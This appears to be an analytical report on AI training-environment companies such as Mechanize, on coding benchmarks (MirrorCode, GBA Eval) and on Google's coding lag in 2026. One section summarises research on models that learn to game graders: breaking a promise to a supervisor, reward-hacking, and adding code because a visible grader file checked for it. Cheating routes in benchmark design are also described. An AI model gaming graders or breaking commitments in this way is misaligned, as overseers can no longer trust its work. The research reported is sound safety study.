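A year after the essay, a benchmark called MirrorCode gave a much better idea of whether models could do replication tasks at all. Epoch AI, the founders' former employer, built it with METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Epoch announced the benchmark in April 2026 and released an expanded version that summer. It has 25 target programs, including small Unix utilities, programming-language interpreters and cryptographic tools.

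The model can run the original program any number of times, on any input, and see the output. It also has the documentation and some example tests, but not the source code or internet access. To pass, the program it writes must produce exactly the same output as the original on all of the hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, 34% of those tests are hidden from the model, so it can't pass by storing a table of the expected answers.

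The grading is designed to rule out whole types of cheating in advance. A model might submit a thin wrapper that secretly runs the original program, so the scoring system moves the model's code to a separate container without the original and compares the recorded output there, out of the model's reach. Epoch AI also explicitly told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded against the current version.

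The best-known result concerns gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The best copies failed one of 2,001 tests, on an obscure command for editing dates. They therefore did not strictly pass, but for practical purposes they succeeded.

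Models reproduced 17 of the benchmark's 25 programs perfectly at least once and came within 1% on four more, according to results quoted in Clark (2026), *Import AI 466*. They did worst on ruff, a tool that checks and tidies Python code, and also struggled with a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. These scores are from summer 2026, and all three developers have since released stronger models. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

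The target programs are open source, so the models had probably seen much of the original code during pretraining, and some of their success could come from memory. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no signs of it and failed on some that did, so memory is unlikely to explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

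MirrorCode therefore supports part of the founders' case by showing that replication tasks can be very long, that a grader can mark them reliably, and that by 2026 the best models could often do them. But it does not test the claim about training. The labs mostly keep secret how they trained these models, and a high score does not show that replication tasks produced the skill or that practising them would improve a model at anything else. Testing the claim would require training two copies of one model with the same amount of computing, one on replication tasks and the other on a different mix, and comparing them on unrelated work.

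### Models that learn to please the grader

Even a grader without loopholes may teach a model something unwanted. One model can score well because it does what its developers intended, and another because it has learned to work out what the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two models act the same and training cannot distinguish them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to separate them. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, written to look like ordinary text. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task,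 which they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the copies behave very differently, the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not have worked as well, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

The researchers applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A version from early in the run broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during RL.

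The researchers used trivial preferences about coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, to test whether the later model was just more responsive to anything it read in the documents. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers as the run went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents gave conflicting preferences for two other parties instead. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and none of these versions was the o3 that OpenAI released, which had been through safety training. Still, the control is fairly convincing evidence that RL had increased the model's attention to the grader in particular.

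Bad graders appear to make this worse. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, that had been deliberately trained to reward-hack. On average, it shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. So a model that learns to exploit a loophole in one environment may become more inclined to look for the grader's preferences in others.

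An obvious precaution when designing a grader is to hide it from the model. In one of the study's examples, a model found a file called grader.py in its workspace and added an irrelevant piece of code because the file checked for it. MirrorCode prevents this by scoring in a separate container, but a model can still guess what a hidden grader probably checks for, and a guess that is usually right will earn as much reward as doing the task honestly.

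This complicates the founders' 2025 plan for thousands of varied environments, which were meant to teach models general skills instead of narrow tricks. Working out what the grader rewards is also a general skill, useful in all of those environments, and Højmark and colleagues expect models to rely on it more as labs do more RL. A supplier can reduce the problem with careful graders, but only the lab that trains the model can check for it, by running tests like these on versions saved during training.

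### Customers, prices and rivals

Anthropic is Mechanize's only publicly identified customer. Two people told TechCrunch that Mechanize was working with the lab on RL environments by September 2025. Kourabi and Patel say Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment companies, and thought it was working with more than a dozen of them. They suspected that it wanted many competing suppliers to push prices down. OpenAI bought from fewer suppliers but spent more on data overall, and was building its own team to avoid paying suppliers' margins. At Google DeepMind, researchers in different teams did their own buying and were particularly interested in coding and in tasks where models operate a computer.

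The sums were large for such young companies. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, though how much it actually spent is not public. Barber and Denain were told that contracts often ran to six or seven figures a quarter. A copy of a simple website cost about $20,000, and a faithful copy of something as complicated as Slack could cost $300,000. Most single tasks sold for $200 to $2,000, but in rare cases an especially complex software task sold for $20,000. Labs paid four or five times as much for exclusive use of an environment.

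Mechanize's costs put it near the top of that range. In 2025 it was offering engineers salaries of $500,000. An engineer on that salary who finishes one task a week costs about $10,000 per task, before computing and management costs. At the usual prices, the company would lose money on every task it sold to only one lab. Unless its actual pay was well below the advertised figure, it must have charged far more than most suppliers or sold the same tasks to several labs.

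In August 2025, the founders had explained why they expected high prices. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assumed that a model would soon produce about 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, in one attempt at a task. At the $15 per million tokens that Elon Musk's xAI charged for its Grok 4 model, an attempt would cost $7.50, and a group of 64 attempts $480. A lab that used the task five times would spend $2,400 on computing. Saving money on the task itself, they wrote, would then be like "putting cheap tires on a Ferrari". They predicted that within about a year labs would be paying a few thousand dollars per task.

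This is a good reason not to buy bad tasks, but it is less useful for deciding what a good one should cost. If competing suppliers can make equally good tasks for $500, a lab has no reason to pay $3,000 merely because its computers are expensive. The prices Barber and Denain heard a few months later were mostly still below the founders' prediction. But long-horizon tasks have strengthened the argument considerably. At the price of the gotree run, 64 attempts would cost about $16,000, and a single 19-day attempt at one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600. When attempts cost that much, a $20,000 task can be worth buying if it works better than a cheap one.

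Supply was growing too. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 environment companies by January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. One of the better-funded, Deeptune, raised $43 million in March 2026 in a round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (Lazarus, *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A to build ‘training gyms’*, 2026). After Mercor bought Deeptune in July, Mercor's head said he had invested in that round mainly because he already had a purchase in mind (SiliconANGLE, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026). Another startup, Prime Intellect, gave environments away through a public hub.

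The newsletter writer andersonbcdefg thought all this made selling environments a good way to earn a quick million dollars but a poor basis for a lasting company. Once models have learned a skill, they can produce unlimited cheap examples of it themselves, so an environment that teaches the skill becomes almost worthless. The work of the low-paid people who used to write and rank chatbot answers had lost its value in the same way. A supplier can keep making new environments, but the easy ones already exist, coding agents help newcomers build more, and paid environments have to be better than free ones. The writer considered a firm like Mercor, which finds experts for the labs, a sturdier business, but thought even that could collapse quickly.

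Much of this fits Mechanize's own account of its work. Every task has to target something that the best models can't yet do, so its existing tasks lose value with each new generation of models and its engineers have to keep replacing them. That makes it more like a specialist consultancy than a software company, which can sell one product for years. The rising difficulty of the tasks helps protect it from competitors. A newcomer with a coding agent can copy a food-delivery website, but probably can't write a fair grader for a job that occupies a leading model for days. This advantage depends on a few people's sense of where models fail, so Mechanize could lose it if they left.

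### The 2026 funding round

On 24 April 2026 Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, including the new money. Distill Intelligence names the investors as Marco Mascorro, Devendra Chaplot and Adam D'Angelo, who co-founded the question-and-answer site Quora. A shorter notice, SignalBase's *Mechanize raises $9.1M seed round*, names Nat Friedman and Patrick Collison instead and gives no valuation. Both men were among the company's original backers, so SignalBase may have confused old investors with new ones, or the two may have invested again.

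The new money bought less than 2% of the company. A few people paying a high price for a small share can produce a high valuation, which does not show that anyone would have paid $500 million for the whole company. Fleet, a rival that copies office software for agents to practise on, reached a valuation of $750 million, according to Palazzolo's *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*, so Mechanize's figure was at least not out of line with its industry.

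Task sales alone don't easily account for that valuation. Mechanize doesn't publish its revenue, but suppose that 30 of its roughly 35 staff each finished 50 tasks a year. Those 1,500 tasks would bring in $3 million at $2,000 each, or $30 million at the rare price of $20,000. Paying those 30 people $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year, and the new money would cover about seven months of that. If the company really paid such salaries, revenue from customers must already have been covering a large part of them. Even if every task sold for $20,000, the valuation would be nearly 17 times annual sales. Investors were presumably counting on fast growth, on selling each task to several labs, or on Mechanize automating more of the work of making tasks, which it had begun to do and hoped to extend.

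## 2025 to August 2026: why Google wanted help with coding

### From first place to a missed deadline

In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 model beat its rivals on benchmarks and gained users so fast that OpenAI declared a "code red", an internal emergency, to protect ChatGPT. By August 2026 Google had fallen behind, as Nolan (2026) describes in the Fortune article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, said his company had briefly ranked a Google model as the smartest in the world. By then, the strongest model Google had released, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

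Google's models had not become worse. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 146 in its June 2025 version, Gemini 3 Flash 151 in December and Gemini 3.1 Pro 155 in February 2026. But Google's competitors were improving too, and its next large model didn't arrive. (Google sells its models in sizes. Flash models are small and cheap, and Pro models are larger and more capable.)

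The missing model was Gemini 3.5 Pro. Many people had expected Google to release it in May at I/O, the company's developer conference, but Google only presented it there and promised to release it in June. Google missed that date and another in mid-July, and still hadn't released the model when August began. Nolan counts three missed deadlines in total.

Bloomberg, drawing on ten current and former employees, reported on 16 July that coding was part of the reason for Gemini 3.5 Pro's delay. Most other articles about the delay that week relayed Bloomberg's story, including Southern's *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (2026) and PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026), so they add little evidence. According to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), Google updated the data it was using to train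 Gemini in late June, hoping to improve its coding, but the results were disappointing.

Google's failed attempt to fix its coding with new data comes closest, of everything reported about the delay, to explaining its interest in Mechanize. The failure gave Google an obvious reason to look for specialists, and Mechanize's whole business is material for training models to code. It is still unclear which material Google lacked. The new data could have been code for pretraining, records of agents at work for mid-training, or tasks for RL. Google could also have had good data and used it badly.

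The same employees gave other reasons for the delay. Google has to satisfy several layers of stakeholders before a release and fit each model into products such as Search, Maps and YouTube. It was also talking with the US government about the model's capabilities and the safety standards the industry should follow. Better training tasks would not address any of these causes. A Google spokesperson said the company was testing 3.5 Pro with partners and quickly releasing a range of models that stayed cost-effective for customers.

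Alphabet's shares fell 4.4% on reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro would be delayed by several months, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews' *Gemini 3.5 Pro 傳延後數月發布，Alphabet 股價挫 4.4%* (2026). In *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro delay deepens doubts over its standing*, Hsiao (2026) described a hardening view among investors and Google's own researchers that the company was falling behind in writing software. Hsiao also described renewed doubts about whether Google's sprawling structure was a liability. The fall in the share price shows that investors were disappointed, but it isn't evidence of how well the model could code.

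One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the mistake dated from the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. It neglected Gemini's coding while its rivals worked on agents. "They dropped the ball a little bit," the engineer said, adding that by the time a company notices such a mistake, months have passed and catching up becomes political. Two colleagues also said the model was late because coding had been a low priority. All three were anonymous and may have had grievances, but a Google spokesperson also conceded that the company needed to improve in coding and agentic work.

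Neglecting coding agents was expensive, given what Claude Code was earning, and they had begun to matter outside programming. Anthropic used the technology behind Claude Code to build Cowork, which organises files and drafts documents for people who don't write code. OpenAI was building a general app on a similar foundation. A lab with a weak coding agent was therefore also badly placed to sell an assistant for office work.

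### What the usual coding tests measured

Google's and OpenAI's models scored almost the same on SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark. It contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects, and a model solves one by changing the code so that a set of tests passes. In June 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved 80.6% of the problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 82.6%, a difference of ten problems, according to a comparison by Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had solved 87.6% and its newer Claude Fable 5 95%.

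Scores varied more on SWE-Bench Pro. Fable 5 solved 80.3% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 58.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.2%, according to PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leads AI coding benchmarks, beats GPT-5.5*. By this measure, Google was far behind Anthropic and slightly behind OpenAI.

Mechanize had argued in May that public benchmarks are a poor guide to how well models code. In their post introducing GBA Eval, Yang and colleagues claimed that many benchmarks understate the best models' ability, because the tests reject correct work or the instructions leave out something the model needs. Until shortly before then, scores on SWE-bench Verified had clustered around 80%. OpenAI examined a subset of the problems and found that nearly 60% of those it examined had tests that would reject a correct solution. On some parts of another benchmark, APEX-SWE, newer models had scored no better than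 older ones, or even worse, although users reported large improvements.

Other flaws inflate scores. A model may find the published fix, or even the grader's code, in a project's stored history, and vague marking criteria may give it partial credit for very little work. Some tasks also measure a different skill from the one intended. If the instructions are ambiguous, the model that best guesses what the grader will accept will score highest. If models lack a permission they need, the top scorer may be whichever one hacks around the restriction.

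Mechanize sells the remedy for all this, so it has an incentive to emphasize it. OpenAI had no stake in Mechanize's sales, so its finding is good support, but it applies directly only to the benchmark problems OpenAI examined. The finding also makes very high scores harder to interpret. A test that fails correct solutions can still pass a model that remembers the original programmer's fix, so part of a score like 95% could come from memory. Mechanize's own evidence is weaker because it comes from confidential work that outsiders can't check. Based on that work, Yang and colleagues wrote that the best models do quite well on tasks of similar difficulty once someone invests in fair grading.

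### How GBA Eval works

Mechanize published GBA Eval on 2 May 2026 to show what one carefully graded task looks like. An AI model has to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch in Rust, a programming language suited to fast, low-level software. The code must compile to WebAssembly, a compact format that web browsers can run. The emulator has to reproduce the console's processor, graphics, sound and timing accurately enough that games behave as they did on the original machine.

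The grader compares the result with Mesen2, an open-source emulator widely regarded as one of the most accurate for this console. Mechanize left Mesen2's emulation code unchanged and added only a way to send it button presses and advance it one frame at a time.

The replay tests are the most original part. They work because the console has no clock to tell the date or time and no analogue controls, and so no source of true randomness. A game's random numbers depend entirely on which buttons the player has pressed and when, so the same presses on the same frames always produce the same game. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, use this to get the "random" events they want. Mechanize left out the few games whose cartridges contained extra hardware, such as the motion sensor in *WarioWare: Twisted!* and the sunlight sensor in *Boktai*.

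Mechanize recorded sequences of button presses in real games, for example to get through the first few levels. The grader sends each sequence to both Mesen2 and the model's emulator and compares their pictures on every frame. The console runs at about 60 frames a second, so two minutes of play gives roughly 7,200 comparisons.

This catches mistakes that a casual player would miss. Suppose the model's emulator runs some instructions slightly too fast. The game looks fine at first, but by the time a recorded button press comes, the random-number routine is at a different point. A different enemy appears, the recorded presses no longer fit the situation, and the character walks into a wall for the rest of the recording. To pass, the model has to get the timing right throughout, so it can't easily satisfy the grader with something that only looks like a working emulator.

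The other two kinds of test cover particular parts of the machine. Procedural tests run small programs that exercise the hardware directly, many of them from test collections that emulator developers already use. They can reveal a faulty instruction that none of the recorded games uses. The audio tests compare the sound produced through direct memory access, a way of sending recorded sound from memory to the speaker without the processor moving each piece. Epoch AI, which takes its results from the public leaderboard, says the overall score combines all three kinds of test and gives replay the most weight.

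Google's models did very badly on this test. In the early results collected by CodeSOTA's *GBA Eval*, GPT-5.5 came first with 53%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 49% and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 with 44% each. GPT-5.4 scored 32%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1%, about the same as the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. The age of Google's models doesn't explain much of the gap, because Opus 4.6 did as well as its replacement, Opus 4.7. These scores are for the models of spring 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger ones since.

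### How much one emulator can show

Google's models were about level with OpenAI's on SWE-bench Verified but did very badly on GBA Eval. Task length explains some of the difference. If any mistake ruins a job, a model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will complete 90% of 20-step jobs, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 82%. For 200-step jobs, the rates fall to 37% and 13%. Real agents notice and fix many of their mistakes, so this is only a rough picture, but it shows how a small difference in reliability can hardly matter in a bug fix but decide the outcome of a long project.

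Certain errors in an emulator also lower its score disproportionately. If the emulated processor gets one common instruction wrong, most games won't start, and the replay tests have almost no correct output to compare. A model could write thousands of sensible lines and still score 1%. The gap between 1% and 53% may partly be due to one emulator starting games and the other narrowly failing to.

MirrorCode is a useful check on the GBA Eval result because it also tests long projects but uses 25 target programs instead of one. Google also came last of the three companies on MirrorCode, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than half as many tasks as Opus 4.7. This suggests that Google was behind its competitors on long projects, but by much less than its near-total failure in GBA Eval indicated.

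Preliminary results from another emulator benchmark suggest that a model's rank on such tests can depend heavily on the choice of machine and on the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work). *Prime Agent* (2026), a paper about one such harness, used EmulatorBench, which averages results over 16 emulators in Rust. The agents received a specification and diagnostic tests but had no existing emulator to consult. Prime Agent successfully built emulators for the Sega Genesis and the Game Boy Color. Claude Opus models had done well on GBA Eval, but the researchers' runs with one failed, which surprised them, even though the model was using its tools successfully.

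Yang and colleagues at Mechanize wrote that the benchmark's rankings don't necessarily reflect general ability in software engineering, and that a full benchmark would also cover debugging, writing good tests and working in large existing projects. These skills are a big part of what paying customers want from a coding agent.

Mechanize also has an obvious commercial interest in the benchmark. The post ends by inviting readers to apply for a job, and it describes GBA Eval as analogous to the work Mechanize does for top labs. A large gap between models is good advertising because it suggests that the labs at the bottom need better training tasks. CodeSOTA, which ranks the benchmark highly for separating models, also sells training environments. Neither company is likely to have rigged the scores, since the right answers come from an emulator that neither wrote. But Mechanize could still choose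 which task to publish, and one on which all the models scored about the same would have been poor publicity.

### Coding scores in the summer of 2026

Two tests unconnected to Mechanize give a better idea of where Google stood as the deal went through. The developers of Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites, gave coding agents 21 tasks and ran each model three times on every task. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on the day they launched the benchmark, and they added it within days, as Ruby on Rails (2026) reported on 17 August. In Ruby on Rails' results as of 2 September, Gemini 3.7 Flash had completed 71% of its runs and ranked 14th of 17 models, while Claude Opus 5 had completed 92% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 84%.

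The other test is Google's own, so a bias against Google is unlikely. It measures how well agents write software for Android phones. In a version of Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* from after GPT-6 Astra's release in September, the scores were 7.3 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 8.0 for the newer 3.8 Flash, 16.7 for Opus 5, 19.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 28.0 for GPT-6 Astra. The margins of error overlap for most of these models, so the exact order is uncertain.

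| Test | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80.6% | GPT-5.5, 82.6% | Opus 4.7, 87.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 54.2% | GPT-5.5, 58.6% | Fable 5, 80.3% |
| MirrorCode | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 32% | GPT-5.5, 44% | Opus 4.7, 56% |
| GBA Eval | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1% | GPT-5.5, 53% | Opus 4.7, 44% |
| Ruby on Rails | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 71% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 84% | Opus 5, 92% |
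| Android | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 7.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.3 | Opus 5, 16.7 |

Google comes last of the three in every row, but the size of the gap is much less certain. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complained that companies publish agentic coding scores with very little information about the harness, prompts and tools behind them. Marie wrote that anyone who believed the published numbers that week might have concluded that Meta had the best coding model. The Rails developers applied the same rule to every model by running each at its maker's default effort setting, though a default can suit one model better than another.

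The last two rows also compare a small Google model with its rivals' large ones, because Google had no new large model on sale. The comparison fairly reflects what customers could get from Google, but it is a poor guide to what its researchers could build. The small models were also cheap. A full run of the Android test cost about $35 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, $236 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $861 with Opus 5. Google's claim to offer cost-effective models was true, but a programmer who has to fix a failed attempt may not save much.

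### The people who left

While Gemini 3.5 Pro was running late, Google DeepMind was losing some of its best-known researchers. In June, Gemini's co-lead Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI, and within a day John Jumper left for Anthropic. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. David Silver, who had led much of DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, had left earlier in the year to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company now valued at $5.1 billion.

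*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives hiring data, which are more useful than famous names for judging a lab that employs thousands. The data company Zeki used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Of those who left in the most recent 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

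So DeepMind was still growing, and its ratio fell partly because any lab's ratio falls as it matures. For 2025, Zeki gives ratios of 22 to 1 for Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 for OpenAI and 3 to 1 for Meta. Anthropic's research and engineering staff had been growing by about 152% a year, against 27% at DeepMind, and few people at a company of mostly recent arrivals are ready to leave. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind accounted for 49% of such hires in 2022–23 but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Its share would have fallen somewhat even if it had hired as many people as before, because its rivals were expanding in the region.

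Zeki also found what it called a net loss in language models and multimodal systems, the fields closest to Gemini, but DeepMind probably ended the year with more specialists in them than it started with. These specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left over 12 months and 15.6% of those who joined, but the two groups were different sizes. If two people joined for each one who left, about 19 specialists left and 31 arrived for every 100 departures. DeepMind may have lost experience, which the data don't measure, since Shazeer and a new graduate each count as one person. The data also rely on public profiles and miss some staff.

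Staff gave Nolan several reasons for leaving. Rivals were offering a lot of money, and people wanted shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Some were frustrated that Google was behind. Others had joined a research lab but ended up making products for Google, and stricter publishing rules delayed some papers by six months. One engineer who stayed described a long stretch of 60-hour weeks and said constant crunch burns people out.

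Some employees also objected to Google's military work. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, staff in London began campaigning for a union, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over the agreement.

Very little of this could have caused the coding problem. By the engineer's account, Google had neglected coding since the summer of 2025, nearly a year before Shazeer and Jumper left. Jumper's best-known work was on proteins, and the quarrel over the Pentagon had nothing to do with how Gemini was trained. More plausibly, people left partly because they were tired of being behind. Losing them would still make it harder for Google to catch up, and a lab short of people with the right experience has a reason to hire a whole team at once.

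### The leadership change of 5 August

On 5 August Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the lab as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and the title of chief executive was left unfilled. Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind for 13 years, took charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for developers.

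The same day, Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, another of its most senior engineers. Two prominent researchers, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, went with them. Google became a founding investor in the new company, so they left on friendlier terms than if they had joined OpenAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the two changes were unconnected.

Outsiders mostly read the leadership changes as an admission of failure. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, wrote that Google had to catch up on frontier coding to be competitive, but that Hassabis cared more about other research, such as world models (AI systems that learn how an environment behaves). This fits the engineers' complaint about priorities, but Shipper was guessing at Hassabis's motives. A source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved in recent model releases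 than Hassabis, so the changes may have affected daily work on Gemini less than the titles suggest.

People inside the lab worried more about independence. Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One said Google responds to serious underperformance with a huge reorganisation that moves computing power and priorities around. Google denied that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and control of its research. The reorganisation is good evidence that Google's management wanted faster results, but poor evidence about the quality of the models, because a company can replace or keep a lab's head whether or not the lab is succeeding.

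In their messages to staff, Pichai and Hassabis wrote of extraordinary progress, high demand for the Flash models, a new cybersecurity model and more than 900 million downloads of Gemma, Google's family of openly available models. Hassabis said Google was the only company with every layer of the business, from infrastructure to applications. Neither mentioned coding or Gemini 3.5 Pro by name, though Pichai said Google was "super focused on the areas where we need to improve" and Hassabis praised the progress on Gemini 4.

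Most of these claims concern how many people use Google's products, and they can all be true even if its coding agent is third best. Hill-Smith, an outsider, told Nolan that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on having the best models, while Google has its own chips, cloud business and applications and could do very well without having the best ones. Google could therefore withstand being behind for a while, and it could afford to pay heavily to catch up. It had evidently started talks with Mechanize while Hassabis still ran the lab, since Business Insider reported them on the day he stepped down.

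## 2024 to 2026: hiring a startup's people without buying the startup

Google had already paid once for outside help with coding, in its $2.4 billion deal with Windsurf in July 2025. It also made similar deals with the chatbot startup Character.AI in 2024 and with Hume AI and Contextual AI in 2026, without buying any of the four companies.

### The contracts

Companies rarely publish the contracts behind a licence-and-hire deal. The best public account is of Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection AI, maker of the chatbot Pi, because Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) sets out the agreements without the prices.

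Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff individually. The offers did not depend on each other, and the deal set no minimum number of acceptances, but almost the whole team moved, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Inflection signed a non-exclusive licence that let Microsoft use its intellectual property as it stood on the day of signing. For a further payment, Inflection and its shareholders promised not to sue Microsoft over the hiring. Microsoft also enlarged a line of credit it had given Inflection, and temporarily lent back some of its new recruits to provide technical support. Inflection kept its products and technology, appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses.

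Microsoft, which already had a chatbot and didn't want Pi, told the CMA that it needed the licence so the recruits could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. If that is right, the fee paid at least partly for legal protection, and perhaps for the investors' goodwill. The CMA thought the licence also helped the team carry on with its existing plans.

The fee goes to the startup, which owns the technology and can pass the money on to its shareholders. The American Action Forum's *The FTC and Acquihires (Yes, Acquihires)* describes the fee as in reality just a lump sum to pay off early investors. Windsurf paid out its fee as a dividend, according to *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal*, a post by Carta, which keeps share records for startups.

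Dividends can leave out ordinary employees, who often hold options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) instead of shares. Employees typically earn their options over four years (vesting) and get none in the first twelve months. Suppose an engineer joined ten months ago with options over 0.1% of the company. If a buyer pays $1 billion for all the shares, those options could be worth up to $1 million, less the cost of exercising them, provided the contract lets them vest early on a sale. If the $1 billion instead arrives as a licence fee and is paid out as a dividend, the engineer gets nothing because they own no shares. They still have their options, but in a company that has lost its founders and most of its cash.

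| | Share purchase | Licence-and-hire deal | Ordinary hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the money | The shareholders | The startup, which can pay its shareholders, and the recruits | The recruits |
| Who owns the startup afterwards | The buyer | Its existing shareholders | Its existing shareholders |
| Who can use the technology | The buyer decides | Both companies, and anyone else the startup licenses | Only the startup and its licensees |
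| Debts, lawsuits and unwanted products | Come with the company | Stay with the startup | Stay with the startup |
| Notice to US merger authorities | Usually required above a certain value | Usually not required | Not required |

In June 2026, SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy all of Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion in shares (Dina, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*, 2026). Buying a whole company makes sense when its product and customers are worth having, but if most of the value is in a small team, the buyer may not want the rest. One speaker at a panel discussion summarised by Cornerstone Research, an economics consultancy, described licence-and-hire deals as "coordinated hiring events" that let the buyer avoid a startup's liabilities and the assets it doesn't need.

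### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 and started Character.AI with Daniel De Freitas. In August 2024, Google rehired both men in a $2.7 billion deal that also gave it non-exclusive rights to the startup's technology, according to Quartz (2026). Part of the startup's research team also joined Google to improve Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*.

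Shazeer was co-leading Gemini when Gemini 3 briefly overtook its rivals, but the deal gave Google less than two years of his work before he left for OpenAI. Google kept the licence, but by then AI technology from 2024 was of little use to a frontier lab. Many people worked on Gemini 3, so nobody can say how much of its success was due to him. If much of it was, $2.7 billion may have been a reasonable price for a company of Google's size.

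Buying all of Character.AI wouldn't have kept Shazeer at Google either, since employees can leave after any kind of deal. But a buyer that loses the founder after an acquisition still has a company with products and customers, while in a licence-and-hire deal the people are nearly all it has paid for.

### Windsurf

Windsurf had agreed to sell itself to OpenAI for $3 billion. Axios' *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes* (2025) reports that the deal fell apart largely over how much access OpenAI's partner Microsoft would have to the technology. On 11 July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate had expired, and Google announced its own deal the same day. Google said it was taking no stake in Windsurf, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). Google hired about 40 of Windsurf's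 roughly 250 employees, including the chief executive, Varun Mohan, and his co-founder Douglas Chen.

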